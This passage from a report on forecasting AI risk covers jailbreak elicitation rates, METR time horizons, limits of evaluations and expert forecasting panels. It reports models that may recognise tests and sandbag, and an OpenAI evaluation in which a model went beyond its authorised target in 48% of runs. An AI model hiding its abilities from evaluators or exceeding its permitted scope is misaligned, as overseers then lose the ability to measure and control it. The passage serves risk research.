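In a more realistic trial, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts. The researchers also tested which system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, led it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The method's average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method, but it rose to 0.14 on questions where no test prompt had yet made the model favour the bad answer, the cases developers most need to forecast. Answers to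 multiple-choice questions are also weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools.

None of the forecasts extrapolated to more than about a thousand times the number of queries tested. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. The researchers expect the trend to hold that far, but checking it would be expensive.

### Cheaper estimates of rare harm

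Measuring small elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, but testing each query only once can miss many that sometimes produce harmful answers. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it answered each one once. When they sampled 10,000 answers per query, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer.

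The researchers reduced the number of samples they needed by using importance sampling, an old method for estimating rare events. They altered the model's internal activity so that it refused less often. They then sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each harmful one by how much less likely it was in the original. Suppose half the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times less likely in the original. In 500 samples, about 250 harmful answers would each count as 1/5,000 of an answer. The total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives a rate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the researchers would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

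The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the method needs access to the model's weights, and the researchers tried it only on fairly small models that answered single queries without a reasoning step. It also depends on a second AI model to judge which answers are harmful. If that judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 will look like 11 in 10,000, however many samples the researchers take.

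Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change a query's elicitation probability. They had another model reword 309 queries 25 times each, without trying to make the new versions more effective. In one case, rewording a query about spreading xenophobia raised the probability from about one in a million to 19% on Microsoft's Phi-4. A test set with only one wording per query can therefore miss most of the risk.

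The researchers then used 30% of the reworded queries to forecast the worst query among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. As with the landslide map of Matera, a random split made the test easy, in this case because rewordings of the same question ended up in both sets. The second set was also little more than twice the size of the first. The result is therefore weak evidence about new questions or much larger numbers of users.

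### When attackers choose the queries

The forecasts assume that real queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues drew both at random from the same pool, so the assumption held in their experiments. For ordinary users, a developer can come close to meeting it by testing on recent traffic.

Attackers adjust queries that almost worked, keep the versions that succeed and pass them on, so their queries are not a random sample. In the earlier example, the worst query in 100,000 had an elicitation probability of 0.13. The forecast of total harm treats it as one query among 100,000, but an attacker who finds it can send it 20 times and have a 94% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If the attacker posts it on a forum, thousands of people may copy it. The forecast of total harm could then be far too low even if the forecast of the worst query were exactly right.

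Attackers also invent methods that the test pool does not contain, such as spreading a request over a long conversation. The ten highest scores from single queries provide no information about these methods. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attackers could defeat the forecast and suggest measuring elicitation probabilities continuously after release. A developer could then refit the line when new queries score unusually high, much as Google's engineers could have corrected their flu estimates against official figures. This would help the developer notice a new attack sooner, but not predict it.

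### METR's time horizon

The best-known capability trend comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. METR has skilled people complete a set of tasks against the clock, then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits this curve to the model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

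where t is the time the task takes a person and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 70 minutes.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and a model usually finishes them several times faster than a person does. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares METR's human testers to newly hired contractors, who also do not know the code beforehand. An experienced employee may therefore need much less than two hours for a two-hour task. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons were longer or shorter.

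The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's enlarged task suite, the horizon now grows about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), up from threefold a year before 2024. The analysis also forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November 2026, when *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cited a news report that the doubling time was still 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

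A forecast that extends the trend depends heavily on which doubling time it uses. Growth from a 40-hour working week to a 2,000-hour working year is fiftyfold, or 5.6 doublings. That takes about 20 months at the recent pace and more than three years at the older one. The UK government's AI Security Institute has fitted a trend to models' results on cyber tasks, and newer models have exceeded it. A forecast based on that trend would have predicted the newer models' abilities too late.

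Researchers disagree about how the pace of AI progress will change. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives from a simple model that the time horizon must grow in proportion to computing power, so slower investment would mean slower progress. The model rules out a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own development through better software alone.

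Newer evidence makes that assumption harder to accept. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company data. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the gain to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Outsiders cannot properly check this figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

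### The ceiling of the task suite

A test cannot measure ability far above its hardest tasks. In early 2026, METR's suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Statistical choices matter most near that ceiling. METR (2026) tested how these choices affected its estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model on its chart. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public lowered the estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. One attempt to correct for errors in the human times lowered the top estimates by about 30%, although METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

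METR also recalculated the horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's record. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently. Without them, the curve could fall more steeply and reach 50% success at a shorter task length.

METR's published intervals for time horizons often extend a factor of two in each direction, mostly because a different set of tasks would have given a different result. If the horizon doubles every four months, an error of that size shifts a forecast date by only four months. Errors in the doubling time therefore matter more for forecasts several years ahead.

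In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can check, but models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

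Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that models complete much shorter tasks in real work at those companies than METR's chart suggests. The length of the tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart implied. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. His evidence does not contradict METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic, since that finding covers only tasks that are easy to measure.

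### From ability to harm

A capability trend leaves out most of what determines how much harm occurs. For cyberattacks, a simple count of successful ones is

attempts × success rate against an exposed target × share of targets exposed.

The same improvement in a model can be followed by more harm or less, depending on how well targets are defended. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts in a year, half of targets are exposed, and 20% of attempts against exposed targets succeed. They succeed 100 times. The next year, a better model raises their success rate against exposed targets to 60% and leads them to make 2,000 attempts. If half of targets are still exposed, they succeed 600 times, six times as often as the year before. If defenders have used the same model to find and repair flaws, so that only 5% of targets are exposed, they succeed 60 times, 40% less often than the year before.

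How reliable a model must be to pose a risk also depends on the kind of harm. Attackers who can try 20 times without being caught need only a 10% chance per attempt to have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, so even the 50% horizon understates the length of the tasks a model can usefully do for them. Someone who would be arrested after one failure needs a success rate far above 50%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it accurately would require many more tasks.

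The degree of automation does not follow directly from the horizon either. METR (2026) notes that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if a model needs help half as often, its failures are likely to be more complex and take people longer to fix.

The trend is probably most informative about harms that resemble the tasks in the suite. A program that exploits a software flaw either works or fails, so developers can train models to write such programs in the same way they train them to code. A long fraud or an attempt to evade human control would need more judgement about people and unfamiliar situations, where measured progress is slower. The cyber trend is therefore a better early warning than the others, but it cannot show how many attacks to expect.

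### What an evaluation can establish

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do that task, at least under the test's conditions. Failing the test is much weaker evidence that the model can't do it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can give lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds.

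On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the instances of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Treating the original 5% as a limit would have underestimated the model's ability by a factor of 20.

Test results can be wrong even as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because a model can pass a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. It may have seen the answers in training or exploited a flaw in the automatic scoring. METR has people review suspicious runs for this reason.

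Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations can in principle assess misuse of an existing model if the evaluators are better than the attackers at drawing out its abilities. Evaluators can have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. They lose much of this advantage if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them, and they may never match a state's intelligence service.

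This comparison does not hold for loss of control, because the model itself would be using its abilities and might use some that no evaluator had found. Testing before release may also be too late if the developer already uses the model internally.

Evaluators often look for precursors, easier abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous one. For example, an agent might learn to copy files between machines before it could keep itself running on a stranger's server. Barnett and Thiergart object that the dangerous ability may appear before the next test, or that one improvement may produce both abilities at once. METR's steady trend is some evidence against frequent large jumps, but it averages over many tasks, so a single dangerous ability could still appear abruptly.

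Their claim that no amount of testing can establish an upper bound on a model's abilities is stronger than their example supports, because the example shows only what a weak effort missed. If several well-funded teams with full access all fail to make a model complete an attack, amateurs with public access will probably fail too. The claim is more convincing for models that are more capable than their testers.

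### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. The model might act more cautiously, or it might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart argue that either behaviour would undermine an evaluation, but they do not measure how often models do this.

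Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks that it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests and never mistakes real work for a test, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests would make their estimate more precise, but it would still be too low. The straight-line forecast would fail in the same way, even if the test queries matched real ones word for word.

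Awareness of being tested could also raise the measured rate, if a model took risks because it believed that nothing in the test was real. An evaluator who suspects awareness therefore can't correct her result by multiplying it by a fixed factor.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a result that is hard to interpret for this reason. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Such a large drop is good evidence that behaviour changed on these tasks, but the new model may have learned to respect limits either in general or only in situations that resemble the test. Even if the model could not tell it was being tested, 100 runs without a violation would be compatible with a true rate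 of up to 3%.

Evaluators can train a model on examples of a dangerous task to reveal what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work where people already know how to do the task and can supply examples, as with known software flaws. It would not reveal a method that no person has discovered. Evaluators can also use honeypots, which are staged situations where a model appears able to cause harm unobserved. An attempt to cause harm is clear evidence that the model is unsafe, but a refusal does not show that it is safe, because the model may have noticed the staging.

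### Evaluations that fall behind

Even if models behaved the same in tests and in use, evaluators could notice a dangerous ability late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model this delay. They place a model's true level of danger, y, on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity r, the chance of detecting that a model has passed a threshold T is

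1 − e^(−r(y − T)).

With r at 0.5, evaluators have a 39% chance of noticing a model that is one unit past the threshold and an 86% chance when it is four units past. On average, they underestimate the true level by about two units. If they have no tests above level 10, a model at level 15 can score at most 10, however often they repeat the tests. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current limit of ability and tests of much more severe dangers.

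Real dangers do not lie on one scale, and nobody knows r for any actual set of tests. The formula shows which gaps cause delay, but a regulator cannot use it to predict how long the delay will be.

In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) also considered the cost of testing. In METR's data, a test costs about twice as much when the task takes people twice as long. The longest tasks therefore use most of the budget, and evaluators who run short of money are likely to drop them first. Bova simulated this up to 2030 for a threshold of 2^20 seconds of human work, or about 291 hours.

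He compared two ways of deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold. A weighted score, which adds up success rates and gives harder tasks more weight, worked only with nearly a full budget. With less, it detected the crossing late or never, because evaluators had removed the tasks that would have raised the score. METR's curve-fitting method had no such lag, since it can estimate performance on long tasks from results on shorter ones.

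The design of that comparison favours curve fitting. Bova's simulated models all follow METR's curve exactly, with the same steepness, so extending the curve beyond the hardest remaining task is safe. Extending it is much less safe with real models, as METR found with Claude Opus 4.6. Curve fitting remains the better choice on a limited budget, but evaluators still need long tasks.

Bova also assumed that the horizon doubles every seven months. At that pace, it would grow from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 to 291 hours by the middle of 2029. If models could already complete tasks that take a working week in November 2026, and the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 291 hours in the autumn of 2027. Evaluators who had planned for 2029 would have almost two years less to prepare. The faster pace also makes new tests go out of date sooner. Suppose a team needs six months to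 build a harder set of tasks. The horizon grows 1.8-fold in that time at the slower pace and 3.2-fold at the faster one. At the faster pace, tasks twice as long as the best model could manage when the team began would be too easy by the time they were ready.

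## What expert forecasts and quantified risk models can predict

To estimate harm from a capability, forecasters need figures they can't get by testing a model, such as how many criminals will use the capability and how well their targets are defended. Where nobody has measured these, forecasters have to rely on people's judgement. They can ask a panel for the probability of a whole event, or break the event into steps, estimate each step and combine the estimates in a quantified risk model.

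### How researchers run and score panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs many such panels, usually compares experts in a subject with superforecasters, people who predicted events unusually well in earlier tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's white paper on its main AI panel, cites evidence that superforecasters remain accurate over several years, but that evidence comes from geopolitical questions, most of them unrelated to technology.

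A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) applies to forecasts from a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. For a single yes-or-no question, the score is

(p − x)²,

where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 10% scores 0.01 if nothing happens and 0.81 if the event occurs. She does best by reporting what she believes. If she believes 10% and says so, her expected score is 0.09, whereas if she says zero it is 0.10.

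The Brier score is much less useful for rare events. Suppose each event in a series has a true probability of 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.01%. Their expected scores differ by only about 0.0001 per question, and that gap would take about 1,600 independent questions to reach two standard errors. Yet the two forecasts imply expected losses that differ by a factor of 100.

### The existential-risk tournament of 2022

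The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone and then joined online groups of either superforecasters or experts. They typically spent dozens of hours on the task. The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

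The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki. Months of structured debate hardly narrowed this eightfold gap.

By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

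| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. So the participants were not simply pessimistic about technology in general.

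Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast and no evidence that it beat the trend forecast.

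### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports estimates by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters of the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

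Most participants expected no model to do that until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

A later survey gives reason to doubt that the experts' real estimate had risen to 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a slightly broader event, which also included outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. The respondents' median for 2028 was again 0.3%, although o3 had met the condition months before. The samples differed, and some respondents may not have known about o3's result. Still, people asked to imagine a surprising advance may overstate how much it would change their minds.

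The respondents also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a two-hundredfold difference.

Parry and colleagues' forecasters also overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of those with access to chatbots would complete the main tasks, but only 5% did. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 16%. After learning the result, respondents lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates moved closer together. Forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores and, at least once, overestimated its practical help, so raising every forecast by a fixed amount would correct the first error but worsen the second.

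### The 2026 panel on AI timelines

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts new questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, collected from 20 April to 11 May. To meet the survey's demanding definition of AGI, an AI system on sale to the public would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

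There is no single test for AGI, so panelists forecast whether most of the panel would one day agree that it existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The median superforecaster gave 2047.

The 2050 forecast often quoted in news reports leaves out the 20% chance of no AGI this century. Someone who held all the experts' median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 50% chance only by the late 2050s.

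Progress was again faster than the panel's short-run forecasts. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. Doubling every four months from 1.5 hours would have given more than six hours by December, so here too the panel's forecast was lower than a simple trend.

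An earlier survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, asked for forecasts of the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. One reader pointed out that this was 5 problems out of 15. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 62%, so the score is weaker evidence than it seems that the forecast was off by four years.

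The panel has also forecast cybercrime losses, which the FBI counts every year. Reported losses doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. At the recent growth rate, losses would reach about $87 billion by 2031, so even the forecast for rapid progress implies slower growth. That may be right, since three years is a short basis for a trend. But simple trends did well in the 2022 tournament, so planners should want a reason to expect losses below the trend.

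### From short-run accuracy to catastrophe

The same 2026 survey asked experts how likely it was that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress was slow up to 2030 and 10% if it was rapid. Nobody can check these forecasts in time to act on them, so it would help to know whether people who forecast short-run questions accurately also give more reliable answers about catastrophe.

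In the tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. This could mean that the two are unrelated, or that scores on 38 questions are mostly luck. If lasting skill accounted for only a fifth of the variation in scores, and its true correlation with risk estimates were 0.3, the observed correlation would be about 0.13, too small to be statistically significant with 169 people. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% or the experts' 3%, but it doesn't show that skill is irrelevant.

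The experts gave higher probabilities to all four AI results in the table, by factors of between 2.2 and 3.7. Language models improved at all four tasks for much the same reasons, so the results are not independent, and multiplying the factors, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, overstates the evidence. Its weight is probably closer to that of one result than of four.

That evidence also concerns how fast AI improves, which is only one factor in how dangerous it is. A forecaster who considers only the slow and rapid scenarios, accepts the 2026 medians for each, and gives rapid progress a 10% chance would put the overall probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 2.8%. If she then learns that she has been underestimating progress and raises that chance to 50%, her estimate about doubles, to 6%. A correction of that size would not close the gap between people who disagree about whether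 very capable AI is dangerous at all.

### Whether governments should use these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on forecasters' estimates of this risk. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. She could count similar past events, but AI has never caused an extinction. She could calculate the risk from a theory, as scientists can for some purely physical systems, but no such theory exists for AI and society. Otherwise, she must rely on her own judgement, and her record on frequent, short-run events is little evidence of her skill at forecasting rare and distant ones.

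They also object on grounds of legitimacy. A government that imposes costly restrictions owes people reasons they can examine, and a number drawn from experts' intuitions is not such a reason, though it can make speculation look like measurement.

titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, supports the point about past events. An analyst who extended the record of deaths caused by AI would probably get a very low chance of extinction, but that record describes current technology, while the dispute is about systems that do not exist yet.

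In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replied that probabilities are useful for policy even for rare and unique events. People who state probabilities can be held to account once the outcomes are known, at least on questions about AI progress, unlike people who say only that a danger is "real" or "remote". Probabilities can also be used alongside scenarios and verbal predictions.

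Defenders of the numbers add that decisions imply probabilities anyway. A safeguard is worth its cost, in expected money terms, if

probability of harm × share of that probability removed × loss > cost.

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would halve the annual chance of a $1 trillion outbreak. It breaks even if that chance is 0.2% without the safeguard. A government that rejects the safeguard as not worth the money is acting as if the chance were lower, even if no official has written down a figure. Estimates too unreliable to justify a restriction are also too unreliable to show that it is unnecessary.

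This reply shows that a government cannot avoid the question, but it doesn't make anyone's answer reliable. Among Parry and colleagues' respondents, a forecaster at the upper quartile, who gave a probability of 1%, would value the safeguard at $5 billion a year, while one at the lower quartile, who gave 0.005%, would value it at $25 million. The panel's forecasts therefore cannot settle whether to spend $1 billion on it. If it cost $10 million, both forecasters would buy it despite their disagreement.

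Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong against expensive or intrusive policies whose value depends on which expert is right, but much weaker against low-cost measures whose benefits exceed their costs across most of the range of estimates. An official who wants to use a panel should ask for its quartiles and check whether her decision changes between them.

### Breaking a harm into steps

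A panelist who forecasts 0.3% may have reasoned through every stage of an attack or just guessed. Probabilistic risk assessment makes the stages explicit. It became prominent in the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to find sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core.

Suppose a reactor's main pump fails once in 100 years. When it does, the backup fails one time in 50, and when both have failed, the operators fail to cool the core some other way one time in 30. Core damage then occurs once in 150,000 years (100 × 50 × 30).

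Each of the later figures is a conditional probability, the chance that a step fails given that the earlier ones already have. If the usual reason for losing the main pump is a flood, and the flood also stops the backup half the time, the answer is once in 6,000 years. An engineer who tested the backup only on dry days would underestimate the risk by a factor of 25. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) criticizes published attempts to quantify AI risk because they tend to overlook such dependencies.

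*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the method for general-purpose AI. Assessors start from aspects of a system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use. They trace paths from these to harm in society, estimate the likelihood of each path and the severity of the resulting harm, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

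The adaptation has to overcome two differences between a reactor and an AI model. Engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can divide a power system into generators, breakers and cables. An AI system can also adapt to new situations, so it may fail in ways that nobody included in the diagram.

Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask for bands, usually orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. If an assessor puts a path's yearly likelihood between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and its toll between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, the expected toll is between 0.1 and 10 deaths a year. This range reflects how little the assessor knows, but it is narrow enough to distinguish the path from one that is a thousand times worse. It is too wide to distinguish the path from another whose band overlaps with it. Bands also don't account for paths missing from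 the list, and the reactor models that Stirling compared with the record of meltdowns may have had the same weakness.

### Written scenarios and insurance losses

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) begins with the harms missing from such lists. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely only on history give no weight to the last two groups.

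The proposal comes from terrorism insurance. In 2024, a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified the explosive, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. No such attack had occurred, but insurers knew which buildings and workers they covered downwind, so they could estimate claims.

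Carpenter and colleagues want teams of writers to produce equally detailed AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters to estimate how often each would occur and what it would cost. They then treat losses as a compound Poisson process, a standard insurance model in which events arrive at random at a fixed average rate and each causes a random loss. The expected loss is

rate × length of time × average loss per event.

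If underwriters expect a scenario to occur once in 200 years and cost $40 billion on average, it adds $200 million to the expected annual loss.

The severity figures in such an estimate are probably more reliable than the estimated rate of events. Underwriters can find out how many firms depend on a cloud provider and how much a day without it costs them. They have no comparable source for the rate, and it will take them a long time to correct it from experience.

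Detail can also mislead, because each added detail makes a story less probable, yet a vivid story often feels more likely than a vague one. Carpenter and colleagues argue that spelling out causes in detail helps underwriters reject implausible stories, and they recommend keeping the people who write the stories independent of the underwriters. That is sensible, but they support it with a mathematical model rather than a trial with real underwriters. Scenarios can also overlap, so adding up ten versions of the same cloud failure would count one danger ten times.

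### Quantified models of misuse

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a test result to estimate that AI help could raise the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, or 12,000 more expected deaths a year. An abstract on the publisher's website gives an increase from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths, assuming AI enables another 10% of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The inputs come from historical cases, expert judgement and comparison with similar events. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave similar medians, with high uncertainty. Their agreement is weak support at best, because they had seen the report's reasoning.

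Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Each model estimates yearly damage as

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

Small changes in all four factors can multiply into a large change in total damage. Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 in damage. The total is $20 million a year. If AI raises every factor by half, the total rises to about $101 million.

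To estimate the probability of success, the researchers divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They used scores on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench, as a proxy for AI's ability. Nine security experts then estimated how much an AI with a given score would change each factor in one of the risk models. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, discuss their differences and answer again. To make estimates on a larger scale, the researchers prompted language models to act as experts.

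| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| AI's hacking ability | Measured by test scores |
| Attacks and damage without AI | Part measured, from threat reports and past cases; one expert reviewed each model |
| Effect of a given score on attackers' success | Judged by experts or simulated experts |
| Effect on the number of attackers and attempts, and on damage | Judged by experts or simulated experts |

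Test scores are therefore the only direct measurement of AI. The link from those scores to harm is based on opinion, and nobody has checked it against actual attacks.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. They also disagreed more as the test tasks got harder, so the models' estimates are least certain for the most capable AI. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts but often predicted smaller increases in the quantities, with narrower ranges. The narrower ranges are not evidence of accuracy, because a language model can repeat the same assumption across the experts it simulates.

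In seven of the nine models, AI available at the time increased the estimated damage. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the models, and AI did not consistently favour either skilled or unskilled attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

### How errors multiply

Suppose a model multiplies five factors, each with a 90% interval that runs from a third of its central estimate to three times it. Suppose each factor is also lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so each factor contributes an error whose 90% interval extends ln 3, or about 1.10, in either direction.

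If the errors are independent, some will be high and others low, and they partly cancel. The width of the combined interval then grows with the square root of the number of factors:

√5 × 1.10 = 2.46, and e^2.46 ≈ 12.

The total is uncertain by a factor of about 12 either way. If the errors all move together, nothing cancels:

5 × 1.10 = 5.49, and e^5.49 ≈ 243,

which is simply 3 multiplied by itself five times. A central estimate of $100 million would have a range of about $9 million to $1.2 billion in the independent case, and $0.4 million to $24 billion in the other.

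Real errors are probably partly correlated, because one belief can affect several answers. Someone who overrates AI, for example, will tend to overestimate the number of attackers, their success and the damage they do. With a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of factors, the uncertainty is a factor of about 38.

Murray and colleagues combine estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor and multiplies the values. They run the simulation separately for each expert and then pool the results. This keeps one person's high estimates together and so preserves some of the dependence between estimates, but simulation cannot reveal an error that all nine experts share.

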